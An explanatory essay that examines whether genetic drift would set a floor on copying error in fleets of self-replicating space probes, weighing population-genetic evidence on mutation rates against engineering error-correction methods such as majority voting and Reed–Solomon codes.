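# Whether Genetic Drift Sets a Floor on Copying Error in Fleets of Self-Replicating Space Probes

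## Copying errors in self-replicating probes and what a floor would mean

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or a moon, build a factory there and send its copies on to other stars to repeat the process. Nobody has built one. The idea grew out of the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) traces later writers' argument that waves of such probes could cover the whole galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates of between 4 million and 300 million years.

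A fleet is all the probes and local factories that descend from one original design. It grows by copying, and an error in one probe's stored instructions can pass to all its descendants. Living things have the same problem, since none copies its genes perfectly. One explanation, the drift-barrier hypothesis, is that natural selection lowers the rate of copying errors only until further improvements are too small to outweigh chance. The question is whether a similar limit would hold for probes spread over many star systems.

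Writers on probes have mostly treated mutation as a hazard. According to Wiley, Sagan and Newman worried in 1983 about mutant probes that would reproduce without limit. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers mutants that prey on other probes, and raises the possibility that natural selection would produce many species of them. The drift barrier comes from separate research on mutation in organisms, and applying it to a fleet of probes is mostly inference.

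### Von Neumann's scheme

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann set out a self-reproducing machine made of three devices and a description. The description is the stored instructions for building the machine, the counterpart of a genome, and in a probe it would be digital. Device A, the constructor, builds whatever object a description specifies and uses up that copy of the description in the process. Device B, the copier, duplicates any description, whatever it contains. Device C, the control, sets B to copy the description, sets A to build the object from one copy, then attaches a remaining copy to the new object and releases it. If the description specifies A, B and C, the new object is another machine of the same kind.

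Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that if B makes two copies, one is used in construction and the other leaves with the offspring, so the parent ends up with none. B has to make three for both parent and offspring to be able to reproduce. A probe factory that launches many daughters would need B to make three copies each time.

The machine uses its description in two ways. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, calls these translation, in which the constructor acts on what the instructions mean, and copying, in which the copier reproduces the symbols regardless of their meaning. Von Neumann's reason for the split was practical, since a linear string is easy to duplicate, while a finished machine has parts connected in every direction and is hard even to inventory. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes a result by C. Marletto that may give a deeper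 reason. Under physical laws with no design already built into them, the result says, a complex object cannot reproduce accurately by copying its whole body. It needs separate instructions and an accurate way of copying them. If that is right, any probe that replicates accurately enough to be worth sending would have something like a genome.

It would also have something like mutation. Von Neumann imagined a random change to a single element. If the change is in the working machinery, such as the control device, that machine will usually fail to reproduce. If it is in the description, the machine builds a modified offspring that carries the modified description. A change to the part that specifies A, B or C leaves the offspring sterile, so he added a further device, D, which does some other job and plays no part in reproduction. A change to the instructions for D is a heritable error, meaning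 a change in the description that is passed on to later copies indefinitely. Rocha stresses that on this scheme, changes to the hardware alone are not heritable. Whether that holds for real factories, which use machines to make machines, is disputed.

Von Neumann treats A, B and C as either working or failing, but a real copier could probably also work imperfectly. A change to the instructions for B could leave the offspring's copier working but slightly less accurate. Such a change would be a mutator, a heritable variant that raises the error rate; an antimutator lowers it. Everything that follows about evolving error rates depends on such variants being possible in a probe, and von Neumann's outline does not settle whether they are.

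*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, notes that von Neumann's design also has no provision for fuel or energy and no system for maintaining itself. Engineers would have to add these, along with checks on copying. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann gave an example of how much simple checks can reduce errors. A machine that errs once in 10^10 operations will make about 100 errors in a task of 10^12 operations. Three such machines that compare results at every step and go with the majority have about one chance in 33 million of failing anywhere in the task. Modern engineers would also use error-correcting codes, which add redundant data that makes it possible to detect and repair damage. The designed error rate is the error rate per copying that the engineers build in at launch, by whatever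 method.

### Selection, drift and the size of a population

Some errors in a description would have no effect, and a very few might help. The harmful error rate, U, is the expected number of new heritable errors that reduce survival or replication per copying. A copying, or copying generation, is one step from a parent probe or factory to its copy.

Natural selection acts on heritable differences in how many working copies a unit leaves. If an error makes a factory slower than neighbours that draw on the same asteroids, the factory's descendants will tend to become a smaller share of the local population. Selection acts less directly on a mutator, an error that raises the rate of later copying errors. A mutator may do no damage itself, but the lines that carry it gather harmful errors faster than other lines do, and those errors reduce their numbers.

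Genetic drift is change in how common variants are, caused by chance in who leaves descendants. In a probe fleet, a sound factory may lose its only outgoing probe to a grain of dust while a worse one nearby launches three safely. The textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021) shows how strong the effect is in a simple model where the population stays the same size and each generation is drawn at random from the one before. A new variant that makes no difference to survival has about a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation. With a 10% advantage, which the chapter calls enormous by natural standards, the chance is still 33%.

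Drift is stronger in small populations for the same reason that the share of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. In the chapter's model, if a variant makes up a share p of a population of N, its share in the next generation has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. If the variant makes up half of a population of 1,000, its share typically changes by about 1.6 percentage points in one generation. When N is 1, the variant either takes over completely or vanishes.

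That extreme case occurs when a single probe settles a new system. This is a founder event, the start of a new local population from one or a few individuals. (Geneticists often use the term more widely. *Reconstructing the history of founder events* also includes crashes in the size of existing populations.) All the founding probe's local descendants begin with the errors it carries, including errors that selection would have removed from a larger group. In a spreading fleet, founder events happen along the expanding front, the outer edge where probes are settling new systems.

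The N in the formula is the size of an idealised population, in which every individual has the same chance of leaving offspring. Real populations differ from this, so population geneticists distinguish census size from effective population size. Census size, N, is the actual number of replicating units. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, insists on specifying which individuals a census includes. Here, the census of a fleet includes the units at work in settled systems and excludes probes in flight. Effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931 and recognised that Ne can fall far below N when some parents leave many surviving offspring and others leave none.

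A species' effective population size can be far smaller than its number of individuals. *The Population-Genetic Environment* puts the average bacterial species at around 10^21 individuals, while the largest effective sizes estimated for any species are near 10^9. The chapter attributes much of the gap to the physical linkage of genes, which makes a variant's spread or loss depend on the good or bad mutations beside it. A probe that copies its whole description from one parent would have this problem in full, since nothing would separate a good variant from the bad ones it was copied with.

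The drift barrier is the lowest copying error rate that selection can reach and maintain, roughly the point at which any remaining improvement in U is smaller than 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. Whether drift sets a floor therefore depends far more on Ne than on the number of probes.

### An example fleet

Concrete numbers help, and nobody has any real ones. The fleet below is an assumption throughout, chosen to be easy to calculate with.

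| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Star systems settled | 10^11 |
| Length of a hop between systems | about 10 light years |
| Copying generations from galactic centre to rim | at least 5,000 |
| Founding probes per system | 1 |
| Replicating units per system once settled | 1,000, replaced as they wear out |
| Length of the description | 10^15 bits |
| Census size | 10^14 |

The number of systems matches Wiley's figure of roughly 100 billion stars. Wiley assumes about one replication per star in a galactic mission. The example fleet needs about a thousand times as many replications just to fill its systems, and it keeps copying afterwards to replace worn-out units.

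The figure of 5,000 generations is a minimum. It comes from dividing 50,000 light years, about the radius of the galaxy, into hops of 10 light years, and it assumes a straight path with one copying per hop. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, puts neighbouring stars 5 light years apart, which would double the count. Local copying could add more, because a founder needs ten rounds of doubling to become a thousand units, and a probe launched after that could be ten copyings removed from the founder. If this happened at every stop, a lineage would reach the rim after about 50,000 copyings. Replacement then continues for as long as the fleet exists. If a unit lasted a thousand years, each lineage would go through a million further copyings every billion years.

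Copying a description of 10^15 bits (about 125 terabytes) at one error per 10^15 bits would introduce one error on average. The lowest mutation rates that biologists have measured, in some single-celled organisms, are about 10^-11 per DNA letter per generation, according to *The Population-Genetic Environment*. At that rate per bit, each copy would have about 10,000 new errors. For a lineage to average only one error over the whole journey of 5,000 copyings, the rate would have to be about 2 × 10^-19 per bit. These counts include all errors, so U would be smaller, by a factor that depends on how much of the description matters and how much damage a probe can tolerate.

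The effective population size could be much smaller than the census of 10^14, because every unit descends from a local founder that arrived alone, and units in different systems may never compete. Chance may therefore not average out, despite the large census.

### Two questions in one word

Asking whether copying error has a floor can mean asking how low selection could push an error rate that began high, or whether a rate that engineers had set below that level would stay there.

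In organisms, the drift barrier is hard to distinguish from the actual mutation rate, because evolution produced the rate that biologists observe. Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, describe how selection against the resulting harm lowers a species' mutation rate when it rises well above the barrier, while drift lets the rate slowly rise again when it falls below. In that account, the barrier is more like an equilibrium than a hard floor. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* found that rates quickly rose and fell in laboratory populations of asexual organisms, the closest living parallel to probes that are each copied from a single parent.

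A fleet differs in its starting point because engineers set its initial error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that selection in the example fleet could never bring U below 10^-6, but the engineers launched it with U at 10^-12. The 10^-6 limit would not affect the fleet's accuracy at launch. Filling the galaxy would take about 10^14 copyings and produce about 100 harmful errors, so selection would have almost nothing to act on. Whether the rate later climbed towards 10^-6 would depend on how often copying produced a mutator, how much each mutator raised the rate, and how long the fleet lasted. A fleet in which mutators almost never arose could stay far below its drift barrier for its whole existence.

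The drift barrier is separate from the physical limits on accuracy. According to *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, biologists have yet to find a cellular feature that selection has refined as far as physics permits. The barrier limits what selection can achieve, and engineers can aim past it.

One view, extended from biology, is that in any fleet whose units can inherit differences in copying accuracy, the error rate would end up near the drift barrier, whatever rate the engineers had set. Wiley, following the physicist Frank Tipler, argues instead that engineers can make copying so reliable that mutation is negligible, which would make the barrier irrelevant. Kowald argues that imprecise machines build even less precise ones, so the probes deteriorate over the generations even if their description survives intact.

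## The case that genetic drift limits copying accuracy in any evolving fleet

The biologist Michael Lynch developed the drift-barrier hypothesis to explain why some species copy their DNA about a thousand times more accurately than others. His work concerns cells, but the argument depends more on inheritance and chance than on chemistry, so it may also apply to machines.

### How selection acts on an error rate

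The argument starts from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's 1967 point that selection acts on a mutator indirectly, through the harmful mutations it causes elsewhere in the genome. This selection lasts only as long as descendants inherit those mutations together with the mutator.

Lynch's chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* calculates a mutator's disadvantage as the product of ΔU, s and t. ΔU is the number of extra harmful errors the mutator causes per copying, compared with the rest of the population. s is the fraction by which an error reduces the number of offspring. The persistence time, t, is the average number of generations that an error stays with the mutator that caused it.

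When each offspring has only one parent, they stay together until the line that carries them dies out. An error that costs 1% of offspring shrinks its line by 1% per generation, so it lasts about 100 generations on average. In general t = 1/s, which gives:

disadvantage = ΔU × s × (1/s) = ΔU

An error's severity does not affect the total damage it does. An error with s = 0.1 does ten times as much damage per generation as one with s = 0.01, but it lasts a tenth as long. Suppose a fault in one factory's copier raises U from 0.010 to 0.012. In the long run, that factory's line will leave 0.2% fewer copies per generation than its neighbours, whether the extra errors are mild or severe.

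The cancellation only works if s is well above 1/Ne. With an effective population size of 1,000, an error that lowers fitness by much less than 0.1% spreads or disappears mostly by chance, and selection does not reliably remove it or the mutator that produced it. A mutator's disadvantage also takes time to build up, since a new mutator starts with no extra errors. If s is 0.001, the buildup takes on the order of 1,000 copyings.

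Sexual reproduction separates mutators from their errors much sooner, typically after about two generations, because recombination shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations. Setting t to 2 gives a disadvantage of about 2sΔU, which is a fiftieth of the asexual figure if s is 0.01. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, checked the difference by simulation. They introduced a single antimutator into populations of 2,000 and ran each case 100,000 times. The antimutator took over the population 6.4 times as often in asexual populations as in sexual ones, close to what the theory predicts.

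Probes would resemble asexual organisms, because each probe gets its whole description from one parent. All else being equal, selection for accurate copying would therefore be stronger in a fleet than in a population of sexually reproducing animals. The exception would be a fleet whose members traded parts of their descriptions, for instance as software updates, because a faulty copier could then spread without the errors it had caused.

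### Where the barrier lies

An antimutator that removes a fraction η of harmful errors has an advantage of ηU in an asexual population. Drift overwhelms advantages much smaller than 1/Ne, so selection stops improving accuracy at around

U = 1/(ηNe)

Each improvement in copying accuracy makes the next one less valuable. Removing a tenth of errors gives an advantage of 0.1% when U is 0.01, but only a billionth when U is 10^-8.

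The threshold is gradual. The chapter's formula for a new variant's chance of taking over gives an antimutator with an advantage of exactly 1/Ne about 2.3 times the chance of a variant with no effect. An antimutator with a tenth of that advantage is only about 10% more likely to take over than one with no effect.

The table applies this to effective population sizes of 10^3 (which a single isolated system in the example fleet might have), 10^9 (near the top of the range for living species), and 10^14 (the total number of probes in the fleet).

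| Effective population size | Barrier if an antimutator removes half of errors | Barrier if it removes a tenth | Copying generations for selection to have a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | U = 2 × 10^-3 | U = 10^-2 | 10^3 |
| 10^9 | U = 2 × 10^-9 | U = 10^-8 | 10^9 |
| 10^14 | U = 2 × 10^-14 | U = 10^-13 | 10^14 |

The last column shows how long a variant with an advantage of 1/Ne takes to multiply its numbers, relative to its rivals, by about 2.7. If each unit lasts a thousand years, this takes a million years for an Ne of 10^3, a trillion years for 10^9, and about seven million times the present age of the universe for 10^14. In a very large population, selection would eventually lead to the barrier, but no real fleet would have time to get there by selection alone.

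These figures are for the whole description. If 10^12 of the example fleet's 10^15 bits matter to survival or replication, a U of 10^-8 means one error per 10^20 bits copied.

### Why the balance point is higher still

The barrier described so far only stops accuracy from improving, but accuracy can also get worse, because random changes probably produce more mutators than antimutators. Lafond and colleagues explain that many different mutations can break a gene that protects DNA, while few can restore it, and a single mutation is unlikely to bring back a deleted gene. They add that there is little direct evidence that mutators are more common, and that biologists have isolated many antimutators.

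Suppose mutators arise R times as often as antimutators, and each changes U by the same fraction η. For U to stay steady, mutators and antimutators must take over equally often, so an antimutator that does arise has to be R times as likely to take over as a mutator. The chapter's formula gives this ratio of chances as e^(2NeηU). Setting it equal to R gives:

U = ln(R)/(2ηNe)

With η at 0.1 and Ne at 10^9, U settles near 1.2 × 10^-8 if mutators are ten times as common as antimutators, and near 3.5 × 10^-8 if they are a thousand times as common. The balance point therefore rises slowly as the surplus of mutators grows. With no surplus, U changes at random once it is well below the barrier. If antimutators never arise, U never settles, but it rises extremely slowly once each step reduces fitness by much more than 1/Ne.

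R could be very large for a well-designed probe. Its engineers would presumably have used the best checks they knew, so almost any random change to the copier would make it worse.

The formula applies to small changes in the error rate, and selection resists large increases even at much lower error rates. If U is 10^-9 and Ne is 10^9, a mutator that raises U by 10% lowers its line's fitness by only 10^-10 per generation, which is too little for selection to act on. One that raises U a thousandfold lowers fitness by about 10^-6, and selection will nearly always remove it. Selection could more easily protect a probe whose checks either worked fully or failed completely than one whose checks could weaken by degrees.

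The formula also assumes that variants take over one at a time. Lafond and colleagues doubt this for real organisms, because many genes affect the mutation rate. In an asexual population, two antimutators that arise in different lines compete, and at most one can win. This makes selection less effective and raises the balance point further.

### Mutation rates across species

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing species. If it is right, species with larger effective populations should have lower mutation rates.

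Biologists measure mutation rates with mutation-accumulation lines. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) started about 100 lines of each of three bacteria, using a single founding colony for each bacterium. Every one to three days, they moved one colony from each line to a fresh plate. A colony grows from a single cell, so each transfer cut the line down to one individual and gave selection almost no chance to remove any but the most harmful mutations. After about 5,800 to 7,200 generations, they sequenced the DNA and counted the changes. The mutation rate is m/(nT), where m is the number of new mutations, n the number of DNA sites examined and T the number of generations. A chain of probes in which each founds the next settlement alone would face much the same conditions as one of these lines.

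Effective population size (Ne) is harder to measure. Sung and colleagues inferred it from genetic diversity at sites where mutations should barely affect survival. Mutation adds diversity at these sites and drift removes it. The expected diversity is 2Neu in species with one set of chromosomes and 4Neu in species with two, where u is the mutation rate per site, so they divided the observed diversity by 2u or 4u to get Ne.

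In 2012, *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* reported that mutation rates per site fall as effective population size rises and as the amount of coding DNA rises. Selection acts on the total number of harmful errors, so a species with more coding DNA needs a lower rate per site to reach the same U. In *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life*, Lynch, Ali and colleagues (2023) found both patterns within every major group of organisms. They reported that rates span three orders of magnitude across all species.

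The table below uses figures for 8 of the 15 species in Sung and colleagues' comparison. The last column is the rate per site times the number of coding sites, a rough stand-in for U.

| Species | Effective population size | Mutations per site per generation | Mutations in coding DNA per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20,000 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0.49 |
| Fruit fly | 860,000 | 5.2 × 10^-9 | 0.12 |
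| *Mesoplasma florum* (bacterium) | 1.1 million | 9.8 × 10^-9 | 0.007 |
| Mouse | 1.8 million | 5.4 × 10^-9 | 0.19 |
| Baker's yeast | 7.8 million | 2.6 × 10^-10 | 0.002 |
| *Chlamydomonas* (green alga) | 43 million | 3.8 × 10^-10 | 0.015 |
| *Paramecium* (single-celled) | 102 million | 1.9 × 10^-11 | 0.001 |
| *E. coli* (bacterium) | 180 million | 2.0 × 10^-10 | 0.0008 |

The trend is clear, though the data scatter around it. The mouse and *Mesoplasma florum*, for example, have similar effective population sizes, but their figures in the last column differ by a factor of nearly 30.

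The rates for all these species are also far above 1/Ne. For *E. coli*, 1/Ne is about 6 × 10^-9, and the rate in the last column is more than 100,000 times higher. For humans, the rate is about 10,000 times higher than 1/Ne. Harmless coding mutations explain some of the gap, as does recombination, which weakens selection on the mutation rate. Much of the rest could arise because each antimutator improves accuracy only slightly. If a typical one removes only a thousandth of errors, the barrier is at 1,000/Ne. So 1/Ne is a poor guide to where a fleet's error rate would settle.

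These comparisons could be circular. Ne is calculated by dividing diversity by the mutation rate, so if a measured rate is too high, the estimate of Ne will be too low. Measurement errors alone could then make the two appear inversely related. Sung and colleagues therefore looked at insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove stretches of DNA. Cells repair these largely by different means, and their rate isn't used to estimate Ne. The inverse relationship still held, with Ne accounting for 89% of the variation in the genome-wide rate of insertions and deletions on a logarithmic scale. It remained after correcting for shared ancestry.

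Other evidence comes from within species. If the hypothesis is right, selection should do more to refine the copying machinery that a cell uses most. *The Population-Genetic Environment* points out that enzymes that copy only small patches of DNA make many more errors than those that copy whole genomes. Lafond and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two yeasts. Each has a lower mutation rate in the state it usually lives in, which is two sets of chromosomes for baker's yeast and one for fission yeast. If probes followed the same pattern, the backup routines that a factory rarely used would become its least reliable.

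Humans have a high mutation rate per generation, but the chapter puts their rate per cell division in the line leading to sperm and eggs at only about 6 × 10^-11 per site. That is close to the lowest rates in single-celled organisms, which fits the idea that selection acts on the total mutation rate per generation. For a probe, that total would include copying errors from every internal backup made between one unit and its offspring.

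### Disputes over the evidence

The pattern is much less clear among animals. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all animal mutation rates per generation lie between 10^-9 and 10^-8 per site, although generation times vary by three orders of magnitude. They warn that researchers may have tuned their data filters towards rates that look reasonable, but doubt that this explains the similarity. *What Determines Levels of Mitochondrial Genetic Diversity in Birds?* notes that effective population size varies much more among multicellular species than mutation rate does, so the relationship between the two is shallower than one might expect.

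Lifespan is a further complication. Beichman and colleagues note that vertebrates with long generations tend to have small effective populations, perhaps because each animal needs more resources. *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* found that traits such as generation time, age at maturity and number of offspring together explained about 18% of the variation in mutation rates. According to Lafond and colleagues, it also found lower rates in species with larger effective populations. But they also describe a 2026 analysis by Brooke Weinstein and Scott William Roy that tried to separate these influences statistically. It favoured a model in which generation time affects both effective population size and mutation rate, while effective population size has no independent effect on mutation rate. This result contradicts the hypothesis, at least for vertebrates.

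Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2024), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, proposed a version of the drift barrier that accounts for lifespan. They separate mutations that arise before puberty from those that accumulate in sperm and eggs each year afterwards. A mutator that adds mutations every year does more harm in a species that reproduces late, so the strength of selection against it relative to drift depends on gNe, where g is the generation time. In their data, Ne is roughly proportional to 1/√g, so gNe still rises with lifespan.

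This predicts that long-lived species should have lower yearly mutation rates in sperm and eggs. The estimates fit that prediction, at about 3.5 × 10^-10 per site in humans and 1.6 × 10^-9 in mice. By contrast, the rate before puberty is higher in humans, at about 6.3 × 10^-9 per generation compared with 3.8 × 10^-9 in mice. Zhu and colleagues had suitable data for only eight mammals, and they acknowledge that differences in metabolism or sperm production might explain the yearly rates instead. Still, de Manuel and colleagues think that stronger drift and stronger selection could roughly cancel out in long-lived animals, which would explain why rates per generation vary so little.

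A probe could introduce errors when it copies its data each generation, and radiation could also damage the stored data throughout a long flight. In an asexual fleet with a generation length of g years, a storage fault that adds k harmful errors per year has a disadvantage of k × g, so selection can act on it once k is above roughly 1/(g × Ne). With generations of 1,000 years and an Ne of 10^9, that threshold is 10^-12 errors per year. The barrier per generation remains roughly 1/Ne.

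Some researchers have looked for mutators directly. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* points out that the number of new mutations in a child is partly heritable, so variants that affect it must exist. A University of Washington thesis, *Population Genetics of Mutation Rate Evolution* (2026), reports a search of about 200,000 genomes from the UK Biobank, a health database. The search could detect variants in eight DNA-repair genes that raised the mutation rate by as little as 1.5 times. Standard drift-barrier theory predicted that some would be common enough to find, but the search found none.

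The thesis's explanation is that faulty DNA repair also causes cancer and other diseases, so selection against mutators is stronger than their effect on offspring would suggest. The same could be true of probes. If a factory used the same error-checking code to copy its description and to run its machines, a fault in the code would immediately reduce the factory's output. Selection could then hold U below the barrier calculated above.

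*Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (2026) argues that selection acts against excess mutation even in humans and whales, despite their small effective populations. It estimates that people would have about 300 new mutations each, instead of about 100, if their cells copied DNA as inaccurately as *E. coli*. This is compatible with a drift barrier, because tripling an already high mutation rate would greatly reduce fitness, while the barrier concerns changes too small for selection to act on.

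Broader evidence supports the idea that selection is weaker in small populations. In *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026) estimated Ne for 120 species and generally found signs of less effective selection where Ne was small. They did not find larger genomes in those species after accounting for shared ancestry.

### The evidence from asexual organisms

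Asexual organisms are the closest comparison for probes, and they do not fit the simple theory well. All else being equal, they should have lower mutation rates than sexual ones, because a gene variant that raises the mutation rate stays linked to the errors it causes. Lafond and colleagues gathered indirect estimates of mutation rates, based on genetic differences between related species. In all six comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the asexual or self-fertilising lineage had the higher rate.

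The few direct measurements give the hypothesis mixed support. Asexual lines of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* had about 10.2 × 10^-9 mutations per site per generation, compared with 4.3 × 10^-9 in lines that sometimes reproduce sexually. In *Caenorhabditis* worms, however, a species whose members mate with each other had about twice the mutation rate of its self-fertilising relatives. It also had a larger effective population, which under the hypothesis should mean a lower rate.

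Lafond and colleagues suggest that other factors are not equal. In an asexual population, linkage between good variants and harmful mutations reduces Ne by a factor of about e^(U/s). Harmful mutations can build up irreversibly, and mutators can spread with rare beneficial mutations they cause. The review treats these effects as things the theory needs to include, not as reasons to reject it.

The effect on Ne would matter much more in a fleet that copies poorly than in an accurate one. If U is 0.1 and s is 0.01, Ne falls by a factor of about 22,000, which raises the barrier by the same factor. If U is 10^-6 instead, Ne barely falls. Poor copying would therefore weaken selection for more accurate copying.

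### From cells to probes

The derivation of the barrier requires a finite number of units, heritable differences in copying accuracy, and errors that are mostly harmful. It does not refer to DNA. In any fleet that met these conditions, selection could not keep the error rate below a certain level, however advanced the fleet's computers were. This is an inference from Lynch's argument, which is about organisms.

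Error correction does not remove the problem by itself, because the instructions for correcting errors are part of the description. Suppose a fleet has an Ne of 10^9 and a U of 10^-12. A change to the checking code that doubles U reduces its line's fitness by only 10^-12 per generation, far too little for selection to prevent the change from spreading. The same is true of the next doubling. Selection would do little to oppose such changes until U had doubled about ten times, to around 10^-9. How long that would take depends on how often such changes arise, which cannot be determined from the barrier argument.

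The argument also assumes that more accurate lines can replace less accurate ones. If units in different star systems do not compete, selection for accuracy has to work within each system. The effective population there might be only a thousand or less, which would make the barrier higher.

Engineers would have the most control over whether differences in accuracy were heritable. They might design each new probe so that it could not start if its copying instructions differed at all from the original. If that check were reliable and errors could not disable it, the fleet would have no mutators, and drift could not make its copying less accurate.

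## The case that engineered copying makes the limit irrelevant

Engineers could make copying errors extremely rare in several ways, such as adding a check that stops altered copies from starting. If these methods work well enough, selection does not need to keep copying accurate. Mutators also arise from copying errors, so if fewer than one error is expected over a fleet's whole existence, the fleet will probably never contain a mutator.

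### Who expects near-perfect copying

Tipler made an early version of the argument in 1980. As Wiley recounts it, evolution has no foresight, but engineers can build in restrictions that keep any mutated probe from reproducing. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the data that changes if the data change, might be enough. Wiley's evidence that engineers can manage this is ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away. The computer has to restore the charge many times a second, yet hardly any errors get through.

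Wiley also compares the fleet with the human body. Exploring the galaxy takes about 10^11 replications, whereas a body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley reasons that even if engineers did no better than biology, the risk of a cancerous probe would be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe is not much like a cell, since it would have many cell-like parts as well as complex software. The comparison also depends on how long the fleet keeps copying. The example fleet needs 10^14 copyings to fill its systems and, if its units last a thousand years, reaches 10^16 about 100,000 years later. Nicholson and Forgan, whose own simulation assumes that copying never goes wrong, still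 agree that the danger of mutation would not deter every civilisation from building probes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether institutions run by artificial intelligence could keep the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. They argue that digital error correction can virtually eliminate small hardware errors, and that colonies too far apart to communicate could each keep the original goals. They cite Carl Shulman's similar argument from 2012 that mutation should be many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. The same methods would protect a probe's description, which is also digital data.

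The engineer Alex Ellery, who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, applies the argument directly to probes in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024). Ellery holds that coding can prevent mutation to any degree that engineers choose. Ellery attributes the contrast with living things to the energy that cells spend on physically repairing DNA, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit back. Lynch's explanation is different. On the drift-barrier hypothesis, the accuracy of copying in cells would stop improving even if better repair took no extra energy.

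### Voting among copies

The simplest protection is to store several copies of every bit and use the majority value. If a computer regularly compares the copies and resets any that differ from it, the data survive unless most copies of the same bit go wrong between two checks.

Suppose a probe's computer stores several copies of each bit and compares them once a day, and each copy has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance of flipping per day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory. With five copies, an error gets through only if at least three flip on the same day. There are 10 ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^3, or 3 × 10^-32. With seven copies, at least four have to flip, and there are 35 ways to pick four, so the chance is about 35 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^4, or 2 × 10^-42.

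The table applies this to the example fleet's description of 10^15 bits.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of an error per bit per day | Expected errors in the description per day | Expected errors in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 15,000 | 5 billion |
| 3 | 7 × 10^-22 | 7 × 10^-7 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^-32 | 3 × 10^-17 | 1 × 10^-11 |
| 7 | 2 × 10^-42 | 2 × 10^-27 | 6 × 10^-22 |

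If a unit lasts a thousand years, the last column also gives the amount that storage adds to the designed error rate per copying. With seven copies, which would take about 875 terabytes of storage per unit, this amount is far below any drift barrier that a real fleet could have. All 10^14 units together would accumulate about 0.06 errors over a billion years, so the fleet would probably have none. With five copies, it would have about a billion. Only some of these errors would be harmful, so U would be even lower.

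These results are very sensitive to the assumptions. With seven copies, the error rate rises with the fourth power of the raw rate, so if radiation made bits flip a thousand times as often, the error rate would be a trillion times higher. The time between repairs matters too. A probe travelling 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to arrive. If it made no repairs on the way, seven copies would leave about 3 × 10^-9 errors per flight, or about 300 errors over the 10^11 flights that settle the galaxy. Nine copies would reduce this total to less than 0.001. A few more copies could therefore make up for an underestimate of radiation, but engineers would have to add them before launch.

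The calculation also treats every bit flip as independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider this reasonable for small hardware faults, but not for something like a meteor strike, which damages many bits at once.

### Codes that need less storage

Voting takes a lot of storage for the protection it gives. Block codes use storage more efficiently by adding check bits that each depend on several data bits. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a different set of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, at least one check fails. Three checks can pass or fail in eight combinations, one for no error and one for each of the seven positions, so the pattern of failures identifies which bit to flip back.

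A code can correct up to e errors in a block if any two valid blocks differ in at least 2e + 1 places, because a block with e errors is then still closer to the correct version than to any other valid block.

Spacecraft often use Reed–Solomon codes, which group bits into symbols. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe one that is part of the standard for sending data from spacecraft. Each block has 223 data symbols and 32 check symbols of eight bits each, and the code can correct any 16 wrong symbols. A burst of damage within one symbol counts as a single error however many bits it changes.

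This code adds about 14% to the storage, compared with 600% for seven copies. With the same raw error rate and daily repair, data would be lost only if at least 17 of the 255 symbols in a block went wrong on the same day. The chance of that is about 3 × 10^-143. Independent bit flips are then no longer the main danger, since a design mistake in the decoder, for instance, would be far more likely to corrupt the data.

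Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 explains why a little extra storage can reduce errors so much. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the largest share of the transmitted bits that can carry data reliably. As long as a code stays below that share, longer blocks can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. The theorem also covers storage, so a description that sits in memory for a century counts as a message sent through a noisy channel.

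If a channel flips each bit with probability p, its capacity is 1 − H(p), where:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

When p is 1%, the capacity is about 0.92, so in principle slightly more than 9% of extra storage is enough to reach any target error rate. Majority voting would need 19 copies to get below one error per 10^15 bits. Shannon's theorem does not provide a way to construct such codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best ones today come close to the theoretical limit.

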